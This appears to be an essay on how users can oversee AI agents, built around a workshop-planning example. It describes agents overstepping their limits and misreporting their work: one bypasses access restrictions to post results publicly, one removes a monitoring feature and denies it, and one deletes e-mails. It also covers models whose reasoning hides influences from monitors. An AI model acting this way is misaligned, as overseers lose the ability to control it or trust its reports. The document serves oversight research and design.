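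Grouping several steps into one question also reduces the number of prompts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which suggests that they engage more with a plan. However, someone may reject a plan because they want a different approach, and the laboratory trials found that people often trusted flawed plans. Approving a plan also means approving its steps before anyone knows details such as the terms of the deposit.

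She could read a random sample closely instead of looking at everything briefly. If 5% of the agent's 1,200 steps were faulty, a sample of 60 would contain at least one faulty step about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only one step were faulty, the same sample would include it just 5% of the time. Sampling works for faults that recur, like the empty stand-ins in Bun, and lets her correct the instructions that cause them. It is unlikely to catch a single bad deposit, and if she samples steps only after the agent has taken them, it doesn't help with irreversible ones.

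Standing rules still work when the user is tired or has stopped reading prompts. But people often write permissions that are too broad because they want to get rid of prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Claude Code's automatic mode now sets aside the broadest permissions. A narrow prohibition is safer, but the user has to foresee what to prohibit.

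### A second AI as reviewer

Having another AI do the checking has the most evidence behind it, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. In the study with paid testers, adding all the testers' refusals to the automated check's would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943.

These commands were clearly dangerous, though, even to a reviewer who knew little about the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test, on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as permitted by the user. For instance, someone had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the change's history.

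A check may therefore be weakest on what only the user knows, such as Ana's half-promise to a speaker.

A stricter check catches more overreaching actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's check has a quick, cautious first stage and a second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4%. At these rates, the first stage alone would wrongly stop 102 of 1,200 harmless steps, and the full check would stop about five. Ana could probably give five questions her full attention, but 102 would overload her again.

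The second AI also needs some independence from the first. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its actions are checked, so the agent can't use those explanations to get the actions approved. Sumner's reviewers likewise didn't see the writers' reasoning. But two copies of one model may still miss the same errors, and the regressions in Bun had passed both the reviewing agents and the tests.

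Evidence from real use is more limited. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the sessions, so the difference may have causes other than the mode.

### Neglect or well-placed trust?

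People who rarely intervene may have learned that they rarely need to. Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, only being able to step in when it matters. It interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. It would also be reasonable for people to intervene less as an agent improved. Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

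The approval rate doesn't show whether users have good reason to trust the agent or are neglecting to check it. If users refuse only steps they have good reason to object to, the share they refuse is about *p* × *d*, where *p* is the share of steps they would object to and *d* is the share of those they notice. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. That could mean they would object to 3.3% of steps and notice 90% of those, in which case their trust is well placed. It could also mean they would object to 22% and notice only 13.6% of those, as the testers did, in which case they are neglecting to check the agent.

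Researchers could distinguish the two cases by picking approved steps at random, explaining each one fully to the person who had approved it, and asking whether they still agreed. People would regret about 3 in 1,000 approvals in the first case and almost 200 in 1,000 in the second. Researchers could also measure *d* directly by planting harmless test prompts in people's normal work, with their consent, although this would add more prompts. To study interruptions, they would need to know how often the user stopped the agent before it did damage, and how often nobody stopped it when somebody should have. Following the same people from their first session would show whether they become less careful or just better at knowing when to look.

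Each evening, Ana could audit her approvals by picking five of the steps she approved that day and reading them carefully. She should find one she regrets approving about once every two months if her trust is well placed, and on most evenings if she has been clicking without reading.

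## Is the plan the agent shows the plan it carries out?

Comparing the agent's displayed plan with her own helps Ana only if the agent then does what the displayed plan describes. Suppose she approves the twelve steps on Monday. By Thursday the agent may have moved the workshop to another venue because the first one flooded. It may have kept the venue but given her a reason for choosing it that wasn't the real one. Or it may have signed a contract after she told it to sign nothing. Each case leaves Ana with a different false belief, but not every case stops the two subplans from meshing.

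### How closely agents follow a plan

In many agents, the plan is text that the language model reads with the rest of its input before it chooses its next action. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "advisory", because nothing in the software makes the model follow it. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs faults in code, across four language models. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and test the patch.

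Liu and colleagues score each run on coverage (the share of planned phases that occur), order (the share that first occur in the planned order) and fidelity, which falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. They combine these into

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose Ana's plan is to reserve a room, pay the deposit, order the catering and send dated invitations. If the venue turns out to include lunch and the agent skips the catering, coverage and order are both 3/4 and the score is 0.83. If the agent sends the invitations first and then does the rest in order, only order falls to 3/4 and the score is 0.91. The second run scores higher, although 60 people may be expecting a workshop on a day when no room is available. Compliance is only a rough guide to mesh because it counts departures from the plan regardless of their effects.

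The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy problems, and the two DeepSeek models often left phases out or changed their order. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan to the models every five steps improved their success rates.

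Some of the agreement between plan and behaviour was probably habit. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did much of what it had specified. When they told the models to patch the code before writing the reproducing test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. So an agent may keep to a conventional plan without being guided by it, just as the two painters could both happen to pick green. Ana should be most careful where her plan is unusual, for instance if she wants the agent to hold back the deposit until every speaker has confirmed.

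In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write their own plans and then carry them out. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent took every step the program could check, in the declared order, even if the agent took other actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Test | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
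|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| Code repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

On these figures, an agent with a twelve-step plan would rarely follow all of it. But some of the longest plans were rare, the models were fairly small, and a harmless swap of two steps counts as a failure. People also found it hard to say whether an agent had followed its plan. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, two human judges scored only 0.35 for agreement with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 for agreement with the program.

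Neither study measured how closely agents follow plans that a user has approved, since the plans came from developers in one and from the models in the other. An agent might follow a plan more closely if a user has approved it, but if the plan is still only text in the agent's context, the approval doesn't force it to.

### Changing the plan for good reason

Sometimes an agent should depart from an approved plan. If the venue floods and the agent finds another room, Ana still believes that the workshop is in the old one. Whether their subplans still mesh depends on what else has changed. If the new room is across the street, on the same date and at the same price, Ana can carry on as before. If it is across the city and she has already booked the speakers into a hotel next to the old venue, she has to change her bookings. The agent had an equally good reason to move the workshop in both cases,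 so that reason doesn't determine whether Ana needs to hear of the change before her next step.

Liu and colleagues found some runs in which following the plan seems to have done harm. The model wrote a test because the plan required one, but the test was faulty and the model got stuck trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and produced a correct patch, although it may have seen the solution in training. Overall, the standard plan helped all four models, and for two of them, successful runs followed it significantly more closely than failed runs did.

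So a skipped step can be good judgement or a lapse. Liu and colleagues suspect that some steps drop out because the record of a long run fills up with error messages and file contents, so the plan at the start has less influence. Ana can't tell from the missing step alone whether the agent judged well or lapsed. She could ask the agent why it skipped the step, but she would have to rely on its explanation.

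### When the stated reason isn't the real one

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation wasn't a sign that the model had included everything that influenced its answer.

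Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in about 70% of them. This rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. It also varied by type of hint, from 79% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key to only 36% when the model was told it had chosen the same answer before.

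In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of influential hints, almost twice the rate in the earlier test. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the AI judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Classifying the same responses another way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. These tests show that models often leave out real influences, but Ana can't apply their rates to her own agent.

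Users usually read an agent's answer and not its full reasoning, and the answers seem much less complete. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. One model, gpt-oss-120b, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

Omissions also occur without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary test questions and found that models trained to reason at length generally gave more faithful accounts than other models, but not entirely faithful ones.

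A newer model can be harder to read than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misconduct. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. According to the trade outlet Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

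Fortune (2026) reports that several researchers objected to a technique OpenAI had used in Astra, mainly because they feared other companies would take it further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

Suppose the agent tells Ana that it chose a venue because the building has a lift, but it chose the venue because a booking site listed it first. The room, date and price are as displayed, so the subplans still mesh even though Ana is wrong about the reason. But if the venue floods, she will expect the agent to look for another one with a lift, and she may not think to mention that one of her speakers uses a wheelchair. An inaccurate reason therefore mainly makes mesh harder to restore when plans change, because Ana uses the agent's reasons to predict what it will do next.

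### Acting without permission

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company told a model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions, though, asked participants to post results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The staff had wrongly believed the results would stay inside the company, and any plan of theirs that depended on keeping the method private could no longer succeed.

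OpenAI had more trouble of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles.

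An agent can also exceed its permission because it has lost track of what it was permitted to do. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her e-mails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait apparently disappeared when the software condensed the material. The agent began deleting e-mails, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone.

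When an agent exceeds its permission, the user has a false belief about what can happen without her, and that belief can matter more to her plan than any single step. If Ana tells the agent to sign nothing before Friday, she may spend Thursday negotiating with a second venue because she thinks nothing is settled. If the agent signs with the first venue on Thursday morning, she may have to pay for two rooms. But breaking a prohibition doesn't always stop plans from meshing. If the agent reads letters from Ana's doctor that she told it to leave alone, it has wronged her, but both subplans can still succeed.

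An agent can show its plan accurately and still exceed its permission. In another of OpenAI's cases, the model openly told the user that it was working around a security check. By contrast, Mint's opinion column *Why is AI doing its own thing?* describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring feature it had been ordered to keep and then denied doing so, although it had acknowledged the removal in its recorded reasoning. A user who believes such a denial is worse off than one who has been told nothing, because she has no reason to check.

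It is hard to say how common any of this is. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. Mint's column cites more than 1,600 reports of misbehaviour in real use in 2026, collected by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Some involved agents that made up a user's consent. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period.

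### Limits that don't depend on the agent

If Ana can't be sure that the agent will follow its plan, she can restrict what it can do. A bank that refuses payments above €5,000 will do so whether or not the agent remembers the budget. Read-only access to her inbox would prevent the agent from deleting anything, even if it forgot every instruction. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as saying that several banks already support read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. Users have reason to want such limits because Wells Fargo and Citi hold customers responsible for mistakes by agents they let into their accounts.

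Software can also enforce the order of a plan. Oota and colleagues compared agents that had the plan in their context with agents whose software handed out the steps. The second kind follows the declared order by design. On the household tasks, one model's success rate rose from 48% to 84% when the software divided the task into subgoals and assigned them in turn. But enforcing the order didn't ensure that the agents finished. The three models run this way completed only 79–85% of the planned steps before reaching their action limit.

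A limit may also stop working as agents improve. OpenAI notes that earlier models gave up at the restriction its new model got around in an hour. If Ana relies on a limit because last year's agent never got past it, she may be too confident that it will stop this year's.

A limit on single steps may not limit their combined effect. Suppose Ana requires the agent to ask before spending more than €100 at once. It could still pay the caterer €3,000 in 30 instalments of €100 without asking her. A cap on the total would prevent this. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from its own cases and now monitors long runs as a whole as well as individual actions.

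### Checking what the agent did

Ana can correct a false report if she has a record that the agent didn't write. Her bank statement shows the deposit, and the venue's confirmation shows the date. Such records are better evidence than the agent's log, provided the agent can't change them. Her mailbox's sent folder isn't an independent record if the agent has full access to the mailbox, because the agent could delete a message from it.

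Records only help after the event, and even an immediate alert leaves time for damage. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training bypassed a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In that time, Ana's agent could send all 60 invitations. Records can also omit the agent's reasons. A bank statement shows that the agent paid a second venue, but not whether it did so because the first one flooded.

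The agent could instead ask Ana to approve each departure from the plan. But if the figures for long plans apply here, nearly every twelve-step task would involve at least one departure, and she would soon be approving trivial changes without reading them. She could be asked less often if she approved a range at the start, such as "any room in the city centre on 12 May, with a deposit of up to €2,000". The agent would then need new approval for a room on the 13th, but not for a different caterer or a later search.

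Something other than the agent has to detect the departure, because an agent that has forgotten the plan can't notice when it departs from it. A simple program could check a date or an amount against the approved range, but it would have much more trouble with a step described in words, as the disagreement between the human judges suggests. OpenAI uses a monitor that looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint. It can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. But OpenAI gives no rates, and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

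### What outside tests add

Few users can measure how often an agent oversteps. Outside testers can run the same model thousands of times, including in situations that give it an incentive to ignore an instruction. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person.

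Such testers can reach a different conclusion from the developer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was flagged about half as often for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks. Yet Mint reports that the institute found Astra more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results could be correct, because the institute was testing narrower and more dangerous situations. A user who organises workshops may learn more from OpenAI's results on ordinary tasks, although OpenAI sells the model.

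Tests have limits even when the testers are independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not having observed a failure "does not establish reliability across settings". It also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. New problems can also appear after testing. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. After its context was reset, an agent prepared to copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, though it never did so, and OpenAI is unsure why.

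A test result is also an average over many runs. Ana can't use a 19.2% rate of overstepping to predict whether her agent will sign a contract this Thursday, but she can use it to judge how much to rely on her instructions alone. If the rate applied to her tasks and the tasks were independent, the agent would have about an 88% chance of overstepping at least once in ten tasks (1 − 0.808¹⁰). Her tasks probably tempt the agent less than the researchers' tests did, but at a similar rate she would want limits that hold even when the agent ignores her instructions.

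### Needing to know less

Enforced limits can reduce how much of the plan Ana has to know. The card's €5,000 limit already lets her book her travel without reading the agent's plan or trusting the agent to follow it. She could also have the agent put the invitations in a drafts folder that only she can send from. Of the agent's four public steps, the card would then limit the cost of the deposit and the catering, and the folder would prevent invitations with the wrong date from going out. She would still need to know which date the agent had reserved.

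This is often a better use of her time than reading the plan, because she would have to check it again whenever it changed. A spending cap also leaves the agent free to change its plan for good reasons.

The objection is that limits can't capture every conflict. They work best on things that software can measure or block, such as amounts and access. A room on 13 May costs no more than one on the 12th, so the card's spending limit won't stop the agent from booking the 13th, even though Ana has already published a programme for the 12th. She could add a rule about the date, but she can write rules only for conflicts she has foreseen. A limit set in advance also doesn't change when her plan does, for instance when she invites the speaker with the nut allergy.

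Limits also can't make the agent order lunch. Ana needs evidence that the agent has taken the steps she relies on, such as a confirmation from the caterer.

Ana can't solve the problem by tightening the limits either. If the first venue floods and keeps the deposit, the agent may need another €2,000 to reserve a second room. With a €5,000 cap, it could pay for the new room only by giving up part of the catering. Without the cap, it could keep the event on the same date but spend money Ana needs for speakers' flights. Neither the bank nor the agent can decide whether the room is worth losing a speaker, so somebody has to tell Ana about the flood.
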